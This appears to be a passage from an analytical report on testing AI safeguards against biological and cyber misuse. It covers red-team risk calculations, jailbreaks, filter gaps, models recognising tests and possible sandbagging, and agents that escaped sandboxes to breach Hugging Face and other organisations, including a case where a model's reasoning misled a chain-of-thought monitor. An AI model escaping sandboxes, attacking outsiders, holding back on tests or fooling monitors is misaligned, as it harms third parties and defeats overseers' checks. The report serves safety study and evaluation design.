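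The participants may also have done worse because they used the models poorly. They had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A test of what novices would achieve should include their clumsy prompting, but that prompting would make the trial a poor guide to what an expert could do.

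The models are also well over a year old. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks. In 2026, Anthropic asked six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI, to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease with Mythos 5. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model can sometimes replace rare expertise. But six pairs is a tiny sample, no pair worked without the model, and they produced plans on paper, where Hong and colleagues would expect AI to look most impressive. Neither study shows what a novice could do in a laboratory with a 2026 model, which a risk estimate would need.

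### Models that recognise a test

These comparisons all assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner. A machine was due to dispense the drug, and no pharmacist was on duty. In its working notes, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test" and tried to figure out the correct behaviour.

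A model that detects a test could distort the comparison in two ways. If model A held back in the helpful-only test and completed 30 tasks instead of 70, its safeguards would seem to have blocked 10 tasks instead of 50, and the developer might decide they were hardly needed. If the guarded product refused more often because it detected a test, it would look safer than it is for real users.

To look for deliberate underperformance, Anthropic had an earlier model, Mythos Preview, read 2,440 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, 1,700 of them from a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 working on biology. Mythos Preview flagged nine for researchers to read. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but then decided to do the task. In two, which involved getting DNA orders past safety screening, it wrote that it shouldn't try too hard to evade the screening. The ninth had nothing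 to do with safety. Anthropic concluded that such reluctance probably hadn't changed the test results much, partly because the answers seemed no worse than usual.

Nine in 2,440 is a low rate, but this check can only catch a model whose text shows signs of holding back. The result also shows that removing a model's refusals can leave some reluctance behind, so a helpful-only score can be too low even without scheming.

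Anthropic also tried to measure how often Mythos 5 recognises tests without saying so. It applied probes to the model's activations, translated activations into text, and asked the model follow-up questions. All three methods gave high rates of recognition in Anthropic's behavioural tests, but they agreed only weakly about which tests the model had recognised. Scenarios built from real coding sessions aroused the least suspicion, which is a good reason to build tests from real use where possible.

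In another experiment, researchers tested a model in 200 scenarios while weakening three activation patterns linked to recognising tests, to see whether it would behave worse. Weakening one of the patterns made the model less likely to mention being tested and increased several kinds of bad behaviour, including cooperation with misuse, though help with weapons stayed rare. But weakening some unrelated patterns changed the model's overall behaviour by a similar amount, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that recognising the test had prevented the bad behaviour.

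Testers can also look for scores that are out of line with a model's general ability. For example, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one virology planning task, although the generally weaker Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. One would expect this pattern from a model that was holding back, but Anthropic attributed it to shorter answers that skipped small steps worth points in the marking scheme. A tester could check this explanation by rerunning the task with a prompt that asks for every step.

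## How strong does a safeguard have to be?

Once testers know how much of a model's ability the safeguards block, someone has to decide whether that is enough. Members of the Frontier Model Forum typically start by testing whether a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding what level of safeguards is sufficient. Developers therefore need a way to decide in advance.

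Clymer and colleagues set out one method in their May 2025 example safety case. Their hypothetical developer has a model that could help novices cause large-scale harm without safeguards. The developer has to show that safeguards keep the harm the model is expected to add (in deaths per year, for example) below a threshold.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

The threat actor in the example is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. The developer first estimates the risk without its model by asking experts how many such people try each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success would do.

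Next, the developer estimates how likely the same people would be to succeed with a version of the model without safeguards. This estimate draws on tests of the model's dangerous capabilities.

The developer then needs to know how much the safeguards would slow these people down. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole project, and red-teamers try to get the guarded product to answer them. The red-teamers can reword the requests and take them in any order. Each answer is scored from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model would give). The result is a curve for each red-teamer showing the number of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

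Clymer and colleagues want these red-teamers to be at least as capable and well equipped as a novice attacker. They may buy jailbreaks on the black market and use other AI models. They earn bonuses for getting past the safeguards and own no shares in the developer. The developer tells them when it would have banned their accounts and adds a time penalty, because actual bans would waste expensive time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

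The calculation treats time spent on jailbreaking as a delay. If r is the number of requests, Q the number an attacker would make per day and E(r) the days needed to get r requests past the safeguards, then

chance of success with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance of success without safeguards after r/Q days.

Suppose someone would need 30 days to get everything useful out of the unguarded model, and evading the safeguards would take another 90. That person would need 120 days to reach the same chance of success, and many people would give up before then. Safeguards can therefore greatly lower the risk even if someone patient enough can always break them.

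To get the yearly risk, the developer multiplies the number of attempts by the damage per success and by the average chance of success, taking into account how long people persist. It does this for the guarded model and for the world without the model, and compares the difference with the threshold. (The paper's printed formula for the world without AI uses the unguarded model's success curve, which appears to be a misprint.)

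### A hundred would-be attackers

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Of 100 would-be attackers, 2% succeed unaided and 6% succeed with the unguarded model, so one would expect two successes without AI and six with it. All 100 would persist for at least 30 days, but 80 would give up before day 120. Safeguards that add 90 days therefore put the model's help out of reach of those 80 people, who are left with their unaided chance. The other 20 get its full help:

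80 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.06 = 1.6 + 1.2 = 2.8 expected successes.

The unguarded model would have added four successes, and the guarded one adds 0.8. If the threshold is one extra success per 100 attackers, the developer can release the guarded model. Each attacker the safeguards fail to deter adds 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04 expected successes, so 25 undeterred attackers would add exactly one. The safeguards are therefore strong enough if they deter at least 75 of every 100 attackers.

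Now suppose that someone posts a jailbreak online, and evading the safeguards takes ten days instead of 90. Only 10 people give up before day 40:

10 × 0.02 + 90 × 0.06 = 5.6 expected successes.

That is nearly as bad as having no safeguards.

A more capable model can have the same effect without any jailbreak. If people with the unguarded model succeed 20% of the time instead of 6%, and the safeguards still deter 80 of them, the expected number of successes is again 80 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.20 = 5.6. To keep the increase below one extra success, the safeguards would have to deter 95 people. A red-team result that justified releasing last year's model may therefore be inadequate for this year's, even if the safeguards are just as hard to break.

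The example is more cautious than the paper's formula in one respect. Taken literally, the formula can imply that people with a well-guarded model are less likely to succeed than people with no model, because they spend their time on jailbreaks instead of on the project. Some attackers might waste their time this way, but a developer shouldn't count on it.

### Where does the threshold come from?

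The threshold of one extra success was arbitrary. Clymer and colleagues suggest converting the risk levels in a developer's policy into numbers. The developer could then aim for a guarded model that poses no more risk than a weaker, unguarded model at a lower risk level.

Published policies give developers little basis for working out how strong a safeguard has to be. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares how companies word their thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic's lower threshold and OpenAI's "High" level both describe significant help for people with some technical training who want to make known weapons, but "significant" could mean a rise from 2% to 3% or from 2% to 20%. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy also doesn't specify in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold. Other developers' policies have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI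 Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 10% for quantitative thresholds because the company named the tests it would run but not the scores that would trigger safeguards.

A numerical threshold forces an uncomfortable decision. Say there are five attempts a year and each success would kill 10,000 people. The guarded model in the example raises the chance of success by 0.8 percentage points, so it adds

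5 × 0.008 × 10,000 = 400 expected deaths per year,

compared with 2,000 for the unguarded model. No red team can determine whether 400 is acceptable. That depends on what the model does for medicine, for instance, and on who gets to make the decision. Few companies would want to publish such a number, which is probably one reason why their thresholds consist of words.

### Most of the inputs are judgements

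The estimate of 400 deaths also depends on guesses. Nobody can count the people who would try to make a biological weapon next year, and if there are ten attempts instead of five, the estimate doubles to 800. Errors also multiply, so if the number of attempts, the damage and the increase in the chance of success could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 15 to about 11,000. In the outline of the safety case, expert assessment is the only evidence for several important claims, including the claim that the test requests represent what attackers would ask.

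Clymer and colleagues accept that the results would be highly uncertain, but they argue that an uncertain calculation is generally more helpful than none. They say a developer can choose cautious values where it doesn't know the right ones, but that an estimate that is too cautious will raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit.

Being cautious is harder than this suggests. The method assumes the same number of attempts per year whether or not the model is available, but AI may also encourage more people to try. The think tank RAND (2026) warns that AI is lowering motivational barriers to biological attacks as well as technical ones. Suppose the model's release raises the number of attackers from 100 to 150. With the original safeguards, the expected number of successes is 150 × 0.028 = 4.2, compared with 2 without the release, so the model adds 2.2. A developer who cautiously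 assumed 150 attackers in both cases would calculate an increase of only 1.2. To avoid this underestimate, the developer has to model how the release changes the number of attackers.

Some results depend less on guesswork, such as the share of the unguarded model's extra successes that the safeguards remove. In the example, this share is 80% regardless of the number of attempts or the damage per success, as long as the safeguards don't affect either. The share still depends on how long people persist, but a developer can test whether a plausible change in that estimate would reverse the decision. If the model passes only on the assumption that everyone gives up after a month, the case is weak. The calculation can help find such weak points even if the final death toll isn't credible.

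The example covers only novices on one route to harm, so the developer must argue separately that the model adds no serious risk elsewhere. RAND notes that controls on information and materials may stop a lone individual, but that a state programme is harder to stop and may require deterrence. Hacking involves so many routes that covering them is difficult even before anyone considers safeguards. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges that covering much more of the risk would take many more risk models. Its existing models assume that attackers can use the AI's relevant capabilities, so they estimate the danger of an unguarded system and leave out whether safeguards would block that use, which is the most important step here.

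### After a jailbreak becomes public

Clymer and colleagues make the safety case depend on continued testing after release, because anyone can copy a published jailbreak. The developer keeps its red team searching for jailbreaks, pays outsiders for them, and buys them on the black market if they become cheap enough for a novice to buy. It retrains the model and its filters on known jailbreaks every 24 hours. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

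To check whether responding within a month is fast enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects. That would give the developer two months to notice the jailbreak and one month to respond.

The three months come from example settings, though, and a real developer might have less time. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, but news of a working method could attract more people. People might also share a jailbreak privately for longer than two months. Restricting access is also expensive for a company with paying customers.

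The method also works only for harms that develop slowly. If a few answers are enough to cause serious damage within days, the developer can't wait a month. Clymer and colleagues leave this problem open. For such harms, the safeguards would have to be strong enough at release that no later fix is needed. That is demanding, since the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

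### Refused by one model, helped by another

An attacker who can't get past one model's safeguards can try a different model. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio measured how well this works by sending 398 risky biology prompts to 52 models, ten times each and without jailbreaks. A model counted as refusing a prompt if it refused at least seven times out of ten.

The least guarded model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398 prompts by itself. Adding a second model raised the total to 384, and six models together answered 388, as many as all 52 did. So an attacker with access to one poorly guarded model would gain little from using the others.

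The results were better for four leading closed models tested in July 2026. Together they answered only about 60% of the prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered nothing that the others refused. Adding Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.5 increased the number of answers by 9.3%.

The graders in this test checked only whether an answer contained the kind of information the prompt asked for, so an answer could still be wrong or useless. DeepSeek-V3.1 may well give worse help than the models that refuse would if they complied. But Marshall and colleagues note that open-weight models are steadily improving, and cite an Epoch AI estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

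Real groups already use several models. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for purposes that included designing explosive devices. This shows that a group needn't depend on a single company, though it doesn't prove that the militants switched because one of the models refused.

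Switching changes the example considerably. Say a rival company offers a model that gives anyone a 5% chance of success. The 80 people deterred by the first company's safeguards now use the rival's model:

80 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.06 = 5.2 expected successes.

The safeguards had reduced the expected successes from 6 to 2.8, but now they reduce them only from 6 to 5.2.

The comparison with the threshold also becomes misleading. Clymer and colleagues measure existing risk by imagining that the developer doesn't release its assistant. All 100 attackers would then use the rival's model, and five would succeed. Releasing the guarded model therefore adds only 0.2 successes, and releasing it unguarded adds only one. If the threshold were one extra success, the developer would need no safeguards. Every company could make the same argument about its competitors, and each could be right about its own model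 while five or six attackers in 100 succeeded.

The example safety case partly addresses this. Its red team can use other AI models, so its results can reflect attackers who combine several. Clymer and colleagues also note that society can reduce the damage in other ways, such as hardening critical infrastructure, which helps whichever model the attacker used. But they don't explain how several companies should share responsibility for a risk that none of them creates alone. Each developer could calculate its risk as if its competitors' safeguards were as good as its own. The guarded model would then add 0.8 successes again, and the unguarded one would fail.

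Companies could also make switching easier to detect. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises a RAND report on how to do this. Someone who tries several models and orders materials from several suppliers may look harmless to each company, but the pattern can alarm anyone who sees all the records. RAND therefore recommends that companies and governments share warning signs. This requires infrastructure that no company can build alone, and it presumably wouldn't catch someone running a downloaded model at home.

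### GovAI's proposal for a common standard

It is difficult to tell whether a rival's safeguards are equally good when every company reports different tests. In June 2026, Bhuvana Sudarshan and Luca Righetti proposed a remedy in GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They make seven recommendations:

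1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and false-positive rates on harmless prompts.
2. Use a standard way to report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
3. Assess each major deployment of a model separately, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.
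4. Specify how the required safeguards become stricter as the model's biological uplift grows, even within one capability tier.
5. Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards when new findings emerge.
6. Give vetted researchers access through special programmes as models become more scientifically capable.
7. Add other forms of oversight if those programmes relax the restrictions on the model.

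The second recommendation would supply much of what a risk calculation needs, since it covers how much effort a jailbreak takes and how good the model's answers are afterwards. The fourth addresses a weakness of broad capability tiers. In the example, a model that raises the success rate to 6% and one that raises it to 20% might both count as giving "significant help", even though the first needs safeguards that deter 75 people and the second needs safeguards that deter 95.

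GovAI also found that current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and neglect those in the wider system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It outlined a framework for assessing all of these safeguards and sketched how to combine the results into composite "safeguard levels", which would help people judge whether a deployment's safeguards are adequate against a given threat actor. For example, one level might be enough against a lone novice but not against a well-funded group.

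How evaluators should combine the scores for each layer depends on whether an attacker has to get through all the layers or can go around some of them. If evaluators took an average, excellent filters could make up for an identity check that anyone can pass, even when passing it unlocks a version of the model without those filters. If they used the lowest score, a system could fail because of one weak layer that the others fully compensate for.

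Safeguard levels would be easier to use than a forecast of deaths, because a company wouldn't have to publish a guess about how many terrorists there are. But somebody would still have to judge the same risks to decide which level each model needs, and a single label could make that judgement harder to see. The proposal's main benefit may be that outsiders could compare two companies' results without first working out whether the companies measured the same thing.

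### A minimum based on what competitors already do

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard calls only for defences that developers already use and does not involve estimating the risk. Timm and colleagues argue that defining exactly how robust a model should be is complicated, because attackers vary and look for the weakest point, and that a full safety case requires deep risk modelling. They consider a minimum much simpler to set.

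A common minimum also helps when attackers can switch models, because it targets the models they would switch to. In the rival example, suppose the first company improves its safeguards enough to deter 95 people instead of 80. The expected successes fall only from 5.2 to 95 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.06 = 5.05. If the rival instead raises its own safeguards until they stop the same 80 people, the figure falls to 2.8. Improving the weakest safeguards therefore reduces expected successes far more than improving the strongest ones, at least while the rival's model is nearly as capable.

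But such a minimum doesn't depend on the size of the harm, so the model that raises the success rate to 20% could meet it with the same safeguards as the weaker model, and expected successes would still double from 2.8 to 5.6. FAR.AI plans to update its standard as attacks, defences and capabilities change, but what companies have already built limits how far such a standard can rise.

Companies that copy one another's defences may also copy their gaps. Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one biological topic, which the researchers left unnamed for safety. That topic accounted for 42% to 45% of the risky prompts that the four most cautious models wrongly answered. If nobody in the industry blocks a topic, a standard based on industry practice won't require anyone to block it. A safety case could expose the gap, but only if the experts who write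 its test requests think to include that topic.

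## Does a tested safeguard hold in the product people use?

A red team tests one version of a system, with particular safeguards switched on, through one kind of account. Other people may use the same model through an app, through an API that connects it to their own software, on a cloud platform that resells it, or in a trusted-access programme for vetted customers. Each route can have different filters, and the developer can change them at any time. A test result can therefore be accurate without describing the product that a given user has.

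In June 2026, Anthropic concluded from its tests that breaking its cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That conclusion covers Claude Fable 5 but not Claude Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards. Everyone else therefore depends on Anthropic having chosen those partners well, which jailbreak testing cannot check.

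An average over all routes can hide a gap like this. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests wherever it runs, but one small route that carries 2% of the traffic doesn't have it. If harmful requests are spread like the rest of the traffic, the filter blocks

0.98 × 95% ≈ 93%

of them overall, which looks almost as good. But anyone who knows about the small route can send every request that way and never meet the filter, which is a good reason to follow GovAI's advice and report results for each deployment.

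### A route missing from the list

Some people use a model through channels that its developer may not think of as a product. Anthropic's human feedback platforms, for example, give workers at outside vendors access to its models, in most cases for open-ended conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises what the company disclosed about these platforms in its August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic first deployed models with blocking filters for biological weapons in May 2025, but those filters didn't run on the contractors' traffic until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

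The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages, so reviewers had no record of them. Red-teamers could have spent months attacking the filters in the public app without finding this problem, because the filters worked. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had avoided the classifiers entirely rather than found a jailbreak.

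Identity checks didn't make up for the missing filters. The vendors vetted the workers, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even the threat actors in Anthropic's lower category for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic believes one of these actors could probably have been hired, for instance as a red-teamer.

To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent through the platforms in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read those 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

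This is fairly reassuring, but the check was least thorough where Anthropic thought an attacker was most likely to be, in the roughly 378 red-teaming transcripts from contractors. Someone who had taken the job to misuse the model would have looked like every other contractor in them. If one of the transcripts came from such a person, a random sample of 30 had only about an 8% chance of including it.

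Anthropic also corrected its previous Risk Report, from February, which had rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the contractors' platforms. It now rates the risk at that time as low, and thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely than it did before.

### Filters that stop without anyone noticing

A filter is usually a separate program, so it can crash or take too long to reply. The developer has to choose what happens to messages the filter can't check. Engineers say the system "fails closed" if it blocks them and "fails open" if it lets them through.

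Failing open is tempting because the product keeps working, but the failure is much harder to notice. Nobody complains that a filter has stopped blocking, whereas a filter that blocks everything brings angry messages from customers within minutes.

Suppose a filter catches every request in a test set when it is working, but it is unavailable for 1% of messages and lets those through unchecked. Out of 500 harmful requests, about five would get past it, and the developer might well attribute these to ordinary errors. Someone with no skill who kept resending the same request would get it through after 100 attempts on average.

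### What can change after a test

A developer can change how a system behaves without changing the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test OpenAI built to measure how often a model breaks into the infrastructure around it while working on hacking problems. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production harness (the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work) and ChatGPT's system prompt (its standing instructions).

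That is good for ChatGPT's users, and it means a test of the bare model would have made the product look far more dangerous than it is. But if so much of the protection comes from the harness and the prompt, an engineer who edits either one could weaken it without anyone realizing that the product needs to be tested again. A new model can also improve in one respect while staying the same or getting worse in others. Grok 4.5, for example, resisted biology jailbreaks better than Grok 4.3 but did no better elsewhere.

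Because of such changes, testers sometimes work alongside a developer for months. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute attacked prototypes of the biology safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May to August 2025. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the Institute attacked them again. The Institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by retraining its classifiers and to others by changing the product's engineering or correcting how it enforced its policies.

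The Institute also tested the whole product and found settings that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the classifier by itself would have missed these gaps, because the content never reached the classifier.

By the end, the Institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack on the full system, and set off many moderation flags while developing one. It concluded that a real attacker would probably be banned before finishing one. That prediction is plausible but untested, since OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers. It also applies only where somebody sees the flags and can close the account, and nobody would have seen any flags on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

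### Testing each route

Red-teaming every route as thoroughly as the main product would be expensive, but it costs almost nothing to find out whether a filter is running. Say a tester has five requests, each of which a working filter blocks 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all five would get past a working filter with probability

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003.

So if all five get through, the filter is almost certainly off, or it isn't the one the developer tested. A developer could combine quick checks like this with occasional larger tests:

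1. List every way in which anyone can send the model a message, including staff tools, contractors' platforms and outside testers' accounts. For each route, write down the model version, the safeguards that should run and who has access.
2. On each route, use the kind of account that people have there to send a few requests that the filter should block. Check that the filter blocked them, since the model may have refused by itself, and that the log has a record of it.
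3. Send the same fixed set of harmful and harmless requests on every route, and investigate any route whose results differ from those of the one the red team tested.
4. Stop the filter on a test copy of the system. See whether messages get through and whether anyone receives an alert.
5. Repeat the second and third steps after every change to the model, filters, system prompt, tools or account rules, and the fourth after a change to the software that connects them. Bring back the red team after a major change, or when a quick check gives an unexpected result.
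6. Repeat the second step every day even if nobody has changed anything on purpose.

A daily check could have exposed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms within a day instead of eleven months. But the platforms would have had to be on the list of systems to check, and the company hadn't thought of them as a source of risk. Making this list is probably the hardest part of the procedure, because no test can show that it's complete.

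### Models that anyone can download

According to TechRadar's *Microsoft researchers crack AI guardrails with a single prompt*, brief retraining can remove refusals from a model whose weights are public, in some cases with a single training prompt. A refusal test on the original download therefore doesn't show how the model will respond after an attacker retrains it.

The Microsoft researchers also warned that small amounts of training data can change a model's safety behaviour without making it less useful. A company that retrains a downloaded model for a harmless purpose, such as answering insurance questions, may therefore weaken the model's refusals without any sign of it in the product's ordinary performance. The researchers recommended running safety tests alongside the usual ones.

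A developer could try to build in a more durable safeguard, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of the training text. To test it, the developer would have to let testers retrain the model on the missing material or paste that material into the conversation, as an attacker could. The test would measure the effort needed to restore a dangerous ability, such as the amount of computing and expert work. The developer would also need a wide safety margin, because it can't recall the model when someone finds an easier method a year later.

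### ChatGPT Agent and the two flaws

Testers have to check what an agent can access as well as what it will write. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a product that could use websites through a remote browser, run code in a terminal with limited network access, and read a user's files in services such as Google Drive. Someone who took control of such an agent could do a lot of damage.

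In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for ways to do this. OpenAI gave CAISI's team early access so that they could learn how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new security vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged into.

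CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections in the product blocked their use. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The full attack worked about half the time. If the software specialists and the AI specialists had each tested only their own part, they might have reported that the two bugs were harmless and that the other protections seemed to contain the hijacking risk.

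A success rate of 50% is high for an attack on a product with many users, because the attacker is unlikely to care which users are affected. If 100 users encountered the attack under the right circumstances, it would take control of about 50 sessions.

OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of receiving the report. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether CAISI then tried the attack again. A retest would need to include variations of the attack as well as the original.

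### The Hugging Face incident

When developers test how dangerous a model is, they often switch off the product's other safeguards, so the sandbox becomes the main protection for the outside world.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking problems. It assumed that the agents couldn't reach the internet or communicate with agents working on other problems. Both assumptions were wrong. The agents used previously unknown software flaws to leave the sandbox, share what they found, and break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

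OpenAI states that it had tested and validated the sandbox, but that validation hadn't shown that the sandbox would hold against agents this capable and persistent. OpenAI also didn't re-examine the sandbox properly when signs of failure appeared. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet when it shouldn't have been able to. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down a shared service. The security team repaired the service and closed one known way of gaining extra privileges, but the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the messages or understand their importance. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents were using the internet again.

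The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, about eight weeks after the first sighting, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on.

The test also put unusual pressure on the barrier. It included 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may have had no solution. These 198 made up 22% of the problems but 93% of those the agents discussed with one another during the incident. An agent that has no legitimate way to finish its task and rarely gives up will keep trying other ways. A sandbox that has held for months while agents worked on solvable problems may therefore fail on problems like these.

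OpenAI has since moved to more isolated sandboxes and added network controls meant to prevent any single compromised component from opening a path to the internet. It is also building automated attacks to test these barriers continuously. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol are trained or tested with tools. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

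### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises run with an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's production data.

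Here the barrier had never been in place. Anthropic and Irregular had each relied on a configuration that neither had checked carefully. Neither noticed until Anthropic began its review on 23 July, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either. US Representative Casar's office objected in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it.

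In August, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

The original search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six of those runs, or one in 23,501. At that rate, someone who watched 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing an incident. A long record without incidents is therefore poor evidence that a sandbox is closed. Trying to open a connection from inside the sandbox would have shown within seconds whether it was.

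In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. Anthropic later reran the model from various points in the same transcript, and the model kept attacking in most of the reruns. The good outcome may have been luck, as a single refusal can be. Anthropic also withdrew its suggestion that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks they tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real.

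In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. That is a clear improvement, but the later models still attacked outsiders often enough to need a working sandbox.

Anthropic also tested whether its other safeguards would have stopped the three main incidents. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that check autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads chains of thought after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. That miss is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's claim that its own chain-of-thought monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.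 OpenAI had also used what it knew about the incident to improve those monitors for its investigation, so they may do less well on the next one.

### A boundary that nobody stated

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected agents to the internet but wanted them to attack only a simulated network. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, reports that agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions, including creating fake identities, in 10 of 122 runs. The Institute identified no real-world harm.

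Jungco concluded that organisations can't rely on prompts alone to keep agents within bounds. That is sensible advice, but this test is weak evidence for it. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet, and the Institute named this as a possible cause. The result shows what agents may do when testers leave a boundary unstated, so we can't infer from it how often they would cross one that the prompt clearly stated.

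Anthropic now asks outside testers to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the test environment. An instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, while a model given a false claim that it is offline may treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise.

### Checking the barrier before each test

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It paused its cyber tests and added a classifier that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. It also set conditions for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. These testers should confirm before each evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and check that every problem has a solution. They should also ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision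 and ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.

Checking the connection would have caught Anthropic's failure but probably not OpenAI's, where the barrier looked closed until the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. Having the model try to escape is more likely to reveal such flaws, if it gets as much time as the real test will allow. Anthropic's incidents involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a failed one-hour escape attempt doesn't show that the sandbox will hold for a run that long.

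## What can outsiders learn by testing without the developer's help?

Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to read a filter's logs or check a sandbox from the inside. Without it, they can run only black-box tests, in which they see what an ordinary user sees. They can't switch off the refusals or look up what the filters flagged, and they can't always tell which version of the model is answering.

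Testing without the developer's help has one advantage: the developer can't treat the test as a special case. Because account bans were switched off for their tests, the UK AI Security Institute's testers could only predict that OpenAI would have banned a real attacker. Bans still apply to someone who tests in secret, so that person can see whether they get banned.

### Four chatbots and two imaginary attacks

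The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) ran secret tests of this kind in spring 2026 and released the results on 18 November in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to describe how people could use commercial AI tools for malicious purposes. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose four widely used chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It then randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

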